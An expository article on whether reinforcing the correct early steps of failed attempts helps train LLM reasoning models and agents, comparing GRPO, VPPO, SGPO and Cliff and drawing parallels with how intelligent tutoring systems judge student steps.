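# Does Rewarding the Correct Beginnings of Failed Attempts Teach AI Agents the Wrong Things?

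## What does it mean to reward the beginning of a failed attempt?

Prefix credit is reward that a training method gives to the early steps of an attempt that later failed. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes whatever earned reward more likely. Prefix credit matters most for AI agents because their attempts are long. These agents are language models that work on a task by acting (searching the web, running code, filling in a form) and reading the results. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this literature, puts their attempts at ten to more than a hundred turns, with an average of about 64 in one software-engineering setup. An attempt that long can go well for many turns before it goes wrong, so whoever designs the training has to decide how much reward the good early steps should get.

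### A failed purchase

Online shopping shows the problem on a small scale. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. An agent receives an instruction, searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as colour and size, and ends the episode by clicking the buy button. Suppose a customer wants a black waterproof jacket in size XX-large for under 60 dollars, and the agent does this:

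1. It searches for a black waterproof jacket.
2. It opens a jacket that fits the request.
3. It selects black.
4. It selects large.
5. It buys the jacket.

Shopping agents often fail by finding the right product but buying the wrong variant. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, sorted 62 failed WebShop episodes and found that in half of them the agent had broadly the right product but the wrong size, colour or quantity. *HiPlan* (2025) describes an agent that was asked for 6.76 fluid ounces but skipped the options and bought the default variant. The failure analysis in *SkillPyramid* (2026) shows the same pattern, in which the agent follows a sound procedure but chooses the wrong variant.

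Most people would say that the first three of the five actions deserve reward and the fourth does not. The fifth is harder to judge, because a successful agent also has to buy at that point, but this agent did so with the wrong size selected.

The full record of the attempt is a trajectory, or rollout. Each of the five actions is a step, also called a turn when discussing agents. A prefix is the run of steps from the start up to some chosen point, so actions 1 to 3 form one prefix and actions 1 to 4 another. The first error is the earliest wrong step, here selecting "large". Buying is the commitment step. It ends the task, and the store can mark it right or wrong. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. On the jacket's page, it might give "large" a probability of 0.5 and "XX-large" 0.2, and training changes these probabilities.

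### One number for the whole attempt

The simplest way to train such an agent is outcome reward, which depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded. WebShop's own scoring gives partial credit. The score is the share of requested attributes, options and price limits that the purchase satisfies, multiplied by a factor for the type of product. The jacket meets three of four requirements (waterproof, black, cheap enough), so it scores 0.75, although only a score of 1 counts as success. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains its agents on success alone, so the jacket would score 0. Under either rule, the reward arrives once, at the purchase, and doesn't show which step went wrong.

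A widely used algorithm for turning such rewards into training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt with the others. The result of the comparison is the advantage, a measure of how much better than average an attempt is:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

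Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely. When rewards are 1 or 0 and k of the G attempts succeed, the average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its analysis on this standard deviation. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of √((G−k)/k) for a success and −√(k/(G−k)) for a failure. With two successes among eight attempts, these are about +1.73 and −0.58.

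Every step of an attempt receives the number assigned to the whole attempt. The good search, the correct choices of jacket and colour, and the wrong choice of size all get −0.58.

Giving every step in an attempt the same signal can still work, because training adds up the signals from many attempts. If all eight attempts open with the same search, the two upward pushes of 1.73 from the successes and the six downward pushes of 0.58 from the failures cancel, leaving the search about as likely as before. If the search occurs in both successes but only three of the six failures, it becomes more likely. GRPO can therefore pick out good early steps if it sees enough attempts that differ in whether they include those steps. The signal is more noisy than wrong. Zhang calls equal treatment of all steps a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. The problem grows in longer ones,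 where dozens of correct actions can receive the same penalty as a single wrong call at turn 3.

When every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average, so each advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task. This is normal early in training. Fan and colleagues started with a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed on 14 of the 16 tasks in WebShop and on 9 of the 16 in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, found that over 90 percent of steps had zero advantage under GRPO in early WebShop training. Fan and colleagues also apply a penalty of 0.1 for commands that are not valid actions, so a group of failures can still teach the agent to write valid commands.

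One response is to throw such groups away. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and keeps only those with both successes and failures, so that every task in the batch contributes to the update. This makes training more efficient, but it also discards every good search and every right product in groups where all the attempts failed.

The underlying difficulty is how to divide the credit for one win or loss among the vast number of internal decisions that led to it. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961, in a passage that Fan and colleagues quote at the start of their paper.

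### Paying for single steps

Process reward is reward for individual steps. The scores often come from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score single steps, but they can also come from other sources, such as plain rules. Zeng, Wei and colleagues use rules in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (2025), where an agent may search Wikipedia once before it answers a question. The agent earns 0.2 for a correctly executed search and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the search results. It keeps this reward, up to 0.7, even if it then answers wrongly.

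That is a simple form of prefix credit. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version for mathematical reasoning, in which a process reward model (PRM) finds the first error and the correct steps before it are rewarded.

Even when each step is scored, a good beginning can still be penalized. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version of GRPO with a PRM, in which the advantage at each point is the sum of the normalized scores from there to the end. In the jacket example, the search's advantage would include its own good score and the bad scores for selecting large and buying, so it could easily be negative. Fan and colleagues instead add to each step's advantage a credit based only on that step's score. Two methods can therefore score every step the same way and still train the agent differently, because they differ in how much a later mistake counts against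 earlier steps.

### Three claims about a prefix

People who defend prefix credit tend to say that the beginning of the attempt was good. "Good" can mean correct, viable or helpful, and each claim needs different evidence.

A prefix is correct if it contains no mistake. Liu and colleagues use the term "good prefix" for all the steps before the first error. A judge can in principle determine whether a prefix is correct by checking its steps one at a time, regardless of what happened afterwards.

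A prefix is viable if it can still lead to success. The direct way to test this is to have the model continue from the end of the prefix several times. Zhou and Li estimate a similar property, which they call prefix potential, meaning whether the agent is still on a promising path. Their estimate combines the milestones the agent has reached, how often attempts that passed through similar situations succeeded, and how often those attempts looped.

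A prefix is helpful if the agent is closer to success after it than before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison for the step reward in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They break a task into conditions, which for buying a lotion might be the product type, size, scent and price. They then reward each step according to how much it changes the weighted share of conditions the agent has met, so a step that leaves the share unchanged earns no reward.

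A little notation shows how the claims relate. Write V for the chance that the current policy succeeds from a given point onwards. A prefix is viable if V at its end is above zero. It is helpful if V at its end is higher than V at the start. Correctness doesn't involve V at all. Here is the jacket again, with made-up values of V and the GRPO signal from a group with two successes in eight:

| Step | V afterwards | Change in V | GRPO's advantage |
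|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.25 | | |
| 1. Searches | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| 2. Opens the right jacket | 0.55 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3. Selects black | 0.65 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
| 4. Selects large | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| 5. Buys | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.58 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only their signs and pattern can be usefully compared. The change in V is the textbook advantage of a single step, at least in a store like this one, where the same click always leads to the same page. In a failed attempt, the changes always add up to minus the starting value, here −0.25. The credit assignment problem is how to divide that fixed total among the steps. In this example, step 4 alone lowers V by 0.55, more than twice the total drop, because it also cancels what the first three steps had gained.

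The table also includes a prefix that is viable but not correct. After step 4 the agent has made its mistake, but it can still click XX-large before it buys. V is low because this policy seldom notices the mistake, and a more careful policy would have a much higher V at the same point. Viability and helpfulness therefore depend on the policy, and both can change during training even when the steps in the prefix stay the same.

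Correct steps can also fail to help. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* describes a WebShop agent from 2026 that opened a product, selected the requested colour and size, and then kept clicking the same size until it reached the 15-step limit without buying anything. Each click was a valid action on a correct option. The attempt remained viable up to the fourteenth step, since one click on the buy button would have completed the purchase. But the eleven repeated clicks were unproductive, and a method that rewards every step without a mistake would reward all of them.

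Training needs to measure helpfulness, since a step's advantage is defined as how much it improves the agent's prospects. Helpfulness is also the hardest of the three to establish. If a model continues from a saved prefix many times and succeeds once, that proves the prefix is viable. Showing that the prefix helped would also require starting from scratch the same number of times and succeeding less often. Zhang describes a stricter test for a single step, which involves restoring the exact situation, replacing the step with a stated alternative, letting the attempt continue under the same conditions and comparing the results. A written log cannot replace this test when part of the situation is hidden. Zhang constructs two imaginary worlds that produce identical records of text, actions and outcomes, even though the same action raises the expected reward in one and lowers it in the other.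 The survey warns against combining plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution into one number called "credit".

In practice, designers of prefix credit use substitutes for measuring whether a step helped. Fan and colleagues ask a model whether each step made progress, Chen and colleagues count conditions, and Liu and colleagues check for errors. Error checking is the least direct of these measures, but other people can verify its results.

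Tutoring systems, programs that coach students through problems in subjects such as algebra, have faced the same difficulty for decades. They have to judge each step before the student finishes the solution, often without knowing what the student plans to do next. The part of the system that does this, called step analysis, classifies each step as correct, incorrect or something else.

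## Why reward the beginning of a failed attempt at all?

Prefix credit is worth using only if failed attempts contain work worth keeping and training with prefix credit gets more out of that work than outcome reward already does. Liu and colleagues argue that both conditions hold. They call their first-error method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). In their mathematics problems, a step is one numbered stage of a written solution.

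The argument for VPPO starts from a weakness of process reward models (PRMs). A PRM might score a step at 0.7, but nobody can say what the true score should have been, so training that maximizes the scores may also maximize the PRM's mistakes. People agree much more easily on where a solution first goes wrong, and PRM benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find that point. VPPO therefore uses the PRM only to find the first error.

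### Do failed attempts contain usable work?

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions that Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote early in its training. In 88 percent of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct prefix made up 34 percent of the steps on average. The errors were located by a process reward model (PRM), which identifies the exact step only about 60 percent of the time.

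The 88 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a first step is easy to get right. In one failed solution in the paper, the first step is only to recall two standard series expansions.

The second experiment used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a hard American high-school contest. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Liu and colleagues then cut each wrong solution just before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. On 8 of the 30 problems, all 32 original solutions were wrong but at least one continuation reached the right answer. The opposite happened on one problem.

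The continuations had far more chances to succeed than the fresh attempts. A problem with 32 failed attempts supplies up to 32 prefixes, and so up to 1,024 continuations, against 32 fresh attempts. Suppose the prefixes were worthless, and the model had a 0.3 percent chance of success wherever it started. There would be about a 91 percent chance that all 32 fresh attempts failed, and about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 1,024 continuations succeeded. The same pattern would therefore appear on most such problems even if the prefixes didn't help.

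Extra attempts make a large difference in practice too. Before any reinforcement learning, the same model solves 33 percent of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems within 32 attempts and 47 percent within 128. So the experiment proves that some prefixes on those 8 problems were viable, but it can't show that they were helpful.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, had a 7-billion-parameter model pick the step it thought was the first wrong one in its own failed solution to a programming problem, then write four new continuations from just before that step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged where the first error actually was. When the restart point came before the error Opus identified, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when the prefix still contained that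 error.

This is decent evidence that the position of the first error matters. But it compares clean prefixes with flawed ones, and judging whether clean prefixes help requires comparing them with starting from scratch. Samanta and colleagues report that early in training, continuations from failed attempts succeeded less often than fresh attempts. About half of the restart points they audited in the trained model still contained the error, so this result doesn't count against clean prefixes in particular. Neither paper reports a comparison of clean prefixes and fresh attempts on equal terms.

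### The reward rule

VPPO places rewards at particular points in the text of a solution:

- 1 at the end of a successful attempt
- α at the end of the credited prefix of a failed attempt, where α is a number between 0 and 1
- 0 everywhere else

The credited prefix is the correct prefix minus a short stretch at its end. VPPO leaves out that stretch because the model otherwise learns to split its reasoning into more and more steps.

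Each part of an attempt gets credit for the reward that comes at or after it. Every step of a successful attempt therefore has a raw credit of 1, the credited prefix of a failed attempt has α, and the rest of the failed attempt has 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average:

advantage = raw credit − group mean

To compute the group mean, VPPO first averages the raw credit over each attempt's length. A success counts as 1, and a failure counts as α times the share of its length that earned credit.

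Suppose α = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, and one attempt in a group of four is correct. The other three are wrong, with credited prefixes covering 40, 20 and 0 percent of their length. The four attempts count as 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 toward the group mean, which is 0.325. The credited prefixes get 0.5 − 0.325 = +0.175, and the rest of each wrong attempt gets −0.325.

If another failure with a 20 percent credited prefix replaces the correct attempt, the mean drops to 0.1 and the credited prefixes get +0.4. GRPO would provide no training signal from this group. If instead three attempts succeed and the fourth fails with a 40 percent credited prefix, the mean is 0.8 and the prefix gets −0.3.

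| Group of four | Group mean | Successful attempts | Credited prefixes | Rest of failed attempts | Whole failed attempt under GRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One succeeds | 0.325 | +0.675 | +0.175 | −0.325 | −0.25 |
| None succeeds | 0.1 | | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Three succeed | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.75 |

*Without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the numbers are comparable.

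The last row shows that VPPO doesn't always reward good beginnings. A credited prefix has a positive advantage only while the group mean is below α. With α at 0.5, that advantage turns negative once half of the group succeeds and any failure has a credited prefix. So on problems that the model usually solves, this form of VPPO still punishes the good beginning of a failure, though less than its bad ending.

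Liu and colleagues also tried a variant with a floor, in which the advantage of a credited prefix can't fall below zero. In the third group, the prefix would get 0 instead of −0.3. The floor raised the average score of a model already tuned to follow instructions from 44.0 to 44.8, but it hurt two base models, which have had no such tuning. They explain this by saying that the tuned model writes better prefixes, which deserve more protection. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only one tuned model and a gain of less than a point.

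VPPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would let a group of near-identical failures outweigh everything else in the batch. For example, if four failures have credited prefixes of 20, 20, 20 and 22 percent, they count as 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.11, and their standard deviation is about 0.004. Dividing by it would give the credited prefixes an advantage of about 92, while a lone success among four attempts gets 1.73 under GRPO.

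### What the extra credit changes

One of the paper's examples shows how outcome reward can discourage a good method. The problem is to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One attempt applies L'Hôpital's rule twice and gets the right answer, 1. Another uses an equally good method, expanding eˣ and cos x as series, but makes a mistake when combining the terms and gets 3/2. GRPO makes every step of the second attempt less likely, including the decision to use series. VPPO makes the mistake and the steps after it less likely, but can make the earlier expansion more likely, so the model keeps both ways to solve the problem.

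Liu and colleagues describe a second benefit, for attempts that begin alike and end differently. In the one-success group above, suppose the success and the two failures with credited prefixes share an opening step. Without the division, GRPO's pushes on that step add up to 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25. VPPO's add up to 0.675 + 0.175 + 0.175 = +1.025. The researchers see GRPO's opposing pushes as a conflict that wastes a good opening.

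This second argument is weaker than the first. When every attempt opens the same way, the pushes toward and away from that opening should cancel, as they do for a search that all the shopping attempts share. Rewarding the opening in failed attempts adds an extra push, which makes it more likely whether or not a better one exists.

### An exponential saving, on a very tidy tree

The theoretical case for rewarding correct beginnings is about hard problems, where successes are rare. Liu and colleagues represent a solution as a path through a tree with H layers. At each layer the model chooses between two steps, and exactly one path leads to the right answer. The model starts out choosing at random, so its chance of success is 1 in 2ᴴ, or about one in a million with 20 layers.

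With outcome reward, the model learns nothing until its first success, which takes about a million attempts on average. With prefix credit, it starts learning almost at once, because about half of all attempts get the first step right and earn credit for it. As the first step becomes reliable, about half of the attempts reach the third layer correctly, and learning moves down the tree one layer at a time.

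The theorem turns this into bounds on the expected number of attempts needed to reach a success rate of at least 1 − ε, for any ε below one half. Here η is the learning rate:

- outcome reward needs at least on the order of 2ᴴ / (ηH) attempts
- prefix credit needs at most on the order of (H / (ηα)) · log(H/ε) attempts

Going from 20 layers to 40 multiplies the first bound by about half a million and the second by a little over two.

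The saving is real, but the tree removes most of what makes prefix credit difficult. Because only one path is correct, a step is right exactly when it lies on that path. At the start, every right step also doubles the chance of success. Correct, viable and helpful prefixes are therefore the same, and no step can be correct but unproductive. The proof also assumes that the PRM always finds the exact point where an attempt leaves the path. So the theorem shows the value of a perfect progress signal, but it gives no guarantee for the signal VPPO has in practice, which rewards every step that contains no mistake.

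### How much does VPPO gain?

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition-style problems, with eight attempts per problem, and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. They compared VPPO with GRPO and with two methods that, like VPPO, use step-level judgements. One, which they call Mixed, averages a PRM's scores over all steps and combines the result with the outcome. The other, from *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO) by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), uses the fraction of correct steps to give the whole attempt a single score. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

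| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Mixed | SGPO's score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (tuned) | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO scores highest on all three models, 1.4 to 1.9 points ahead of GRPO. Part of that lead comes from not dividing by the standard deviation, which is unrelated to prefixes. GRPO also improves a little without the division, and VPPO leads that version by 1.0 to 1.5 points. With the division restored, VPPO scores below ordinary GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, with or without the floor.

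The gains are also uneven. On the 8-billion-parameter model, more than two thirds of the average improvement comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025, where the score rises from 5.4 to 12.9. VPPO's lead averages about half a point on the other seven benchmarks, and GRPO scores higher on two of them. The results for the smaller base model are more convincing, since VPPO beats GRPO on all eight benchmarks.

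The choice of α matters mainly at high values. On the smaller base model, α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give averages between 35.3 and 35.4, but at 0.9 the average drops to 33.0, below GRPO. In the group with one success, α = 0.9 would give credited prefixes an advantage of +0.515 and the successful attempt +0.615, so a good beginning would be rewarded almost as much as a right answer.

If prefix credit preserves alternative methods, the benefit should be clearest when a model gets many tries. Liu and colleagues estimated Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, on AIME 2024 and 2025. On the smaller base model, VPPO's lead over GRPO grows from 2.0 points for one attempt to 4.0 for 64, then falls to 3.5 for 128. On the larger model, the lead is 1.4 points for one attempt and 6.6 for 128.

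The tuned model doesn't follow this pattern. VPPO leads by 1.4 points with one attempt and by almost nothing with four. GRPO leads by 0.9 with eight attempts and 0.8 with sixteen, and VPPO leads again by 2.5 with 128. A tuned model may already have enough ways to start a problem that preserving one more helps little, though differences this small could also be noise.

### One score for the whole attempt

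SGPO finds the first error too, but it uses the information differently. Suppose an attempt has five steps and the first error is the fourth. The correct fraction, f, is then 3/5. SGPO turns it into a reward for the whole attempt:

reward of a failed attempt = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(f − γ)))

The two constants control how steeply the reward rises and where. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a failure that is correct for 40 percent of its steps earns 0.27, one at 20 percent earns 0.05, and one at 0 percent earns 0.007. A correct answer earns 1. Liu and colleagues say they got different constants from the method's developers by email, equivalent to β = 10 and γ = 2 in this formula. Those constants make every failure's reward tiny, but in a group containing only failures, dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences large again.

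In the earlier group of four failures, the correct fractions were 40, 20, 20 and 0 percent. After GRPO's normalization, SGPO gives these attempts advantages of about +1.71, −0.44, −0.44 and −0.83, and every step in an attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes the error in the best failure more likely, along with everything after it, and makes the correct steps in the two 20 percent attempts less likely. VPPO would give every credited prefix +0.4 and everything else −0.1.

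The same problem appears in Chen and colleagues' proof for SGPO. They analyse a two-step task and compare attempts in pairs. Write p for the chance of getting the first step right, and q for the chance of then getting the second right. Under GRPO, the update for the first step is proportional to p(1 − p)q, so a model that usually gets the second step wrong learns the first one slowly. SGPO removes the factor q. But its update for the second step is p²q(1 − q), where GRPO's is pq(1 − q), so it learns the second step more slowly. This happens because a half-right failure beats an entirely wrong one, so SGPO also rewards the wrong second step in the half-right attempt. In this toy task the trade is worth making, because when p and q both start at one half, SGPO has the higher chance of full success after every update.

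Chen and colleagues trained five models with both SGPO and GRPO. Averaged over nine benchmarks, SGPO scored higher on all five, by between 0.7 and 2.5 points. They used the step-level score only for groups in which every attempt failed, and only in the first three of twelve passes through the data. Liu and colleagues, however, found that SGPO scored below GRPO on both base models and just above it on the tuned one.

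Chen and colleagues suggest that their method, SGPO, should work best when failed attempts contain a lot of correct work. Many of their failures were sound solutions that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Such an attempt may contain no wrong step to reinforce, so rewarding all of it does little harm. Short attempts that go wrong immediately contain much less correct work for SGPO to reward.

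They also ran the most direct test of whether models can learn from groups of failures, by training two models only on groups in which all six attempts were wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 64.2 to 69.5 percent on AMC 2023, another school contest, and from 17.1 to 20.4 percent on AIME 2024, while its results on two other benchmarks changed by less than a point. When trained only on correct attempts, the same model reached 66.9 and 18.8 percent on the two contests. GRPO discards all-wrong groups, but they were useful for training at least this model.

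### Rewarding good beginnings, or only sparing them?

A newer method raises the possibility that correct beginnings mostly need to be spared the penalty for failure. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to find the first mistake in each failed attempt. A setting called λ controls how much positive credit the prefix, the part before that mistake, receives as a share of what a successful attempt gets. At λ = 0, the prefix gets no positive credit but avoids the penalty applied to the rest of the attempt.

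The version with λ = 0 did best, averaging 65.7 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, against 64.7 at λ = 0.5, 64.0 at λ = 1 and 61.7 for GRPO. Solutions were also about 30 percent longer at λ = 1 than at λ = 0. Because Cliff recentres its advantages afterwards, the advantage of a correct prefix can end up slightly below zero. In the group with one success, if the attempts are equally long, the correct prefixes get about −0.09, while the rest of each failure gets −0.66.

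Han and colleagues included a control that many such papers lack, in which the second model judges whether each attempt is right but every step still receives the same advantage. In mathematics, Cliff beat this control by 1.0 to 3.4 points across both trained models and all three judges. In programming, it led by 0 to 1.2 points. So finding the first mistake adds something beyond the help of a second model in mathematics, but much less in programming.

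When every attempt in a group fails, Cliff at λ = 0 can't learn from the group because there is no penalty to remove from the correct prefixes. Its gains must therefore come from groups with both successes and failures, where GRPO already has a signal but penalizes good steps along with bad ones. The case for positive credit in groups where every attempt fails rests on VPPO and SGPO.

None of these experiments involves an agent like the one in the shopping example. The models solve mathematics and programming problems, and Samanta and colleagues also tested theirs on some science and general-knowledge questions. Each model writes its whole answer without a web page or program responding along the way. The models have between about 4 and 32 billion parameters, and VPPO's largest has 8 billion. Han and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues both list agents as future work.

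## How do tutoring systems judge a step without knowing the student's plan?

Most tutoring systems judge a step without working out what the student intends to do next. They compare the step with solutions the designers anticipated, or check whether it breaks a rule of the subject. Both methods usually show whether the step is valid, but it is much harder to determine whether it brings the student closer to an answer.

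VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes six tutoring systems that each run two loops. The outer loop chooses the next task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes and can give feedback or a hint each time. Simpler homework programs have no inner loop and check only the final answer, much as outcome reward does.

Step analysis, which happens inside the inner loop, can classify a step as correct, incorrect, non-optimal or unrecognizable. VanLehn defines an incorrect step as one that the tutor should comment on to meet its teaching goals, so instructors have to decide, for example, whether the steps of a needlessly long solution count as correct. For Sherlock, a system that trained Air Force technicians to repair electronic equipment, instructors at two bases classified the same steps differently because time mattered more at one base and the cost of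 parts mattered more at the other.

### Five steps in one physics problem

A problem from *Algebra Subsystem for an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Shapiro, 2001) shows how the main designs differ. A car starts from rest and speeds up at a constant rate, reaching 20 metres per second after 50 metres. What is its acceleration?

Write vi and vf for the initial and final speeds, s for the distance, t for the time and a for the acceleration. The answer is 4 m/s², and the car takes 5 seconds. Suppose that students enter these equations:

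- **Textbook equation:** vf² − vi² = 2as, which gives the answer directly, since 400 = 100a
- **Time equation:** s = ½·vf·t, from a student who wants to find the time first and then divide the speed by it
- **Unit conversion:** vf = 72 km/h, which only restates the given speed
- **Wrong sign:** vf² + vi² = 2as
- **Missing 2:** vf² − vi² = as

The equation with the missing 2 is false, since 400 does not equal 200. The equation with the wrong sign is wrong as a general formula but true for this car, because vi is zero.

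### Matching a step to known solutions

A model-tracing tutor solves the problem alongside the student. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe how their algebra tutor does this using rules its designers wrote, such as "if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, divide both sides by a". When the student fills in a cell, the tutor infers the goal from which cell it is, finds the rules that apply and works out what each would produce. The tutor accepts the entry if it matches one of the results. Otherwise it reports that it doesn't recognize the step.

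When a student chooses a cell on the screen, the choice reveals their immediate goal, which helps the system find their plan. The system gets no such clue when students can write any equation in any box.

Many model-tracing tutors also contain faulty rules, which they use to recognize and explain common mistakes. Corbett and colleagues report that enthusiasm for cataloguing mistakes had faded by 1997. Lasting misconceptions were rarer than researchers had assumed, and an influential 1989 study found that feedback tailored to a student's mistake worked no better than reteaching the correct method.

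For the car problem, a model-tracing tutor with rules for the standard equations of motion would accept both the textbook equation and the time equation. It would reject the unit conversion unless it also had a rule for changing units. Some early tutors were stricter and required one prescribed path. *Software for Evaluating Relevance of Steps in Algebraic Transformations* (Prank, 2013) gives the example of a tutor that treated dividing before subtracting in 2x = 11 − 3 as an error, although it is valid algebra.

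Example tracing replaces the rules with recorded solutions. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes software that lets a person creating a tutor solve a problem on the screen and stores the solution as a graph. Each link in the graph is a step, and branches represent different ways to solve the problem. The tutor compares the student's step with the links leading from the current point. If the step fits several solutions, the tutor can keep them all as possibilities until later steps rule some out, so it doesn't have to settle on one plan early.

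Authors can build these tutors without programming, which Aleven and colleagues estimate cuts development costs by a factor of four to eight. But the tutors work only for solutions the author foresaw, as Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller (2012) point out in *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs*. If the author of the car problem recorded only the direct solution, the tutor would reject the time equation. Recording one more solution would fix that, but a long task may have far more valid solutions than anyone can record.

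### Checking a step against the subject

A constraint-based tutor checks whether a student's work breaks any principles. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, is the standard example. Each of its constraints has a condition for when it applies and a requirement that must then be met. In one exercise, students have to retrieve film titles from a table called "movie". A student who writes "movies" instead breaks a constraint, and the tutor can explain why the name is wrong.

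This design doesn't need the student's plan because it assumes that the student's current solution contains all the evidence of a mistake, however the student got there. Many constraints compare the student's work with a stored correct solution, so the design requires one. Autexier and colleagues note that hints drawn from this stored solution can mislead a student who is solving the problem another way.

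One constraint for the car problem might be that any equation linking squared speeds to acceleration and distance must agree with the textbook equation. The wrong sign and the missing 2 would both violate it. The time equation and the unit conversion would violate no constraint, so the tutor would accept them.

Andes, a physics tutor developed at the University of Pittsburgh and the US Naval Academy, checks whether a student's equation is true of the situation in the problem. It colours correct entries green and incorrect ones red. Early versions tried to list every equation that a student could derive from the basic ones, but N basic equations can produce on the order of 2ᴺ combinations. Even a problem about two blocks joined over a pulley had 45 basic equations. Andes couldn't produce the list for 27 of the 115 problems it used in autumn 2000.

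Shapiro replaced the list with a much simpler test. Andes solves the problem once, puts the resulting numbers into the student's equation and checks whether the two sides are equal. The time equation becomes 50 = ½ × 20 × 5, which is true, so Andes turns it green.

The wrong-sign equation also turns green, since 400 + 0 = 2 × 4 × 50. Shapiro acknowledges that any instructor would mark it wrong, as the older Andes would have. The new version has some protection against equations that are true by accident. When a problem leaves a quantity open, such as the mass of two colliding balls, Andes assigns it a hidden, arbitrary "ugly" value that a student is unlikely to match by chance. This protection doesn't help here because the problem sets the initial speed to zero.

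The table shows the verdicts if the model-tracing tutor has no rule for changing units and the example-tracing author recorded only the direct solution.

| Student's equation | Model tracing | Example tracing | Constraints | Andes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vf² − vi² = 2as | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| s = ½·vf·t | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| vf = 72 km/h | reject | reject | accept | accept |
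| vf² + vi² = 2as | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| vf² − vi² = as | reject | reject | reject | reject |

None of the designs tests whether the unit conversion is useful. Model tracing and example tracing reject it because no author included it, and the other two accept it because nothing is wrong with it.

### What to do with an unrecognized step

VanLehn describes three policies for steps that the system can't classify. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a widely used model-tracing system, treats them as wrong, on the assumption that it can recognize every correct step. SQL-Tutor treats them as right, because students may find correct solutions that its designers didn't think of. The third policy is to tell the student that the system doesn't recognize the step.

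The choice would matter even more when training an agent. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor's policy would penalize good strategies that the designers hadn't foreseen. SQL-Tutor's would reward any step in which the judge found no error, including steps it couldn't interpret. The equivalent of admitting ignorance would be to give the step neither reward nor penalty, which seems safest when a task has many valid routes and the judge can recognize only some of them.

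Agents would also produce many more unrecognized steps than students do. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) explains that older rule-based tutors were hard to scale partly because they couldn't handle free-form input and relied on structured screens to limit what students could enter. An agent's reasoning and search queries are mostly free-form text, which is one reason to use language models as judges instead.

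### Correct but unproductive steps

The unit conversion is a correct but unproductive step, like the shopping agent's repeated clicks on a size it had already selected. VanLehn reports that Andes's instructors considered colouring true but unnecessary equations yellow, then decided to leave them green to keep the system simple.

Correct but pointless entries can even raise a student's score. *The Andes Physics Tutoring System* (VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) explains that Andes puts little weight on the final answer because students almost always reach it with the system's help. The score depends largely on the proportion of entries marked green, meaning correct, with adjustments for good habits and for hints that give the step away. If a student has six green entries and two red ones, 75 percent are green. Adding four correct but pointless unit conversions would raise that to 83 percent.

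*Are Self-explaining and Coached Problem Solving More Effective When Done by Pairs* (2008) seems to contradict this. It reports that Andes marked true entries as incorrect if no solution needed them. This is probably because Andes checks equations numerically but compares other steps, such as drawing a vector, with a list of expected ones. It would then turn an unnecessary vector red but an unnecessary true equation green.

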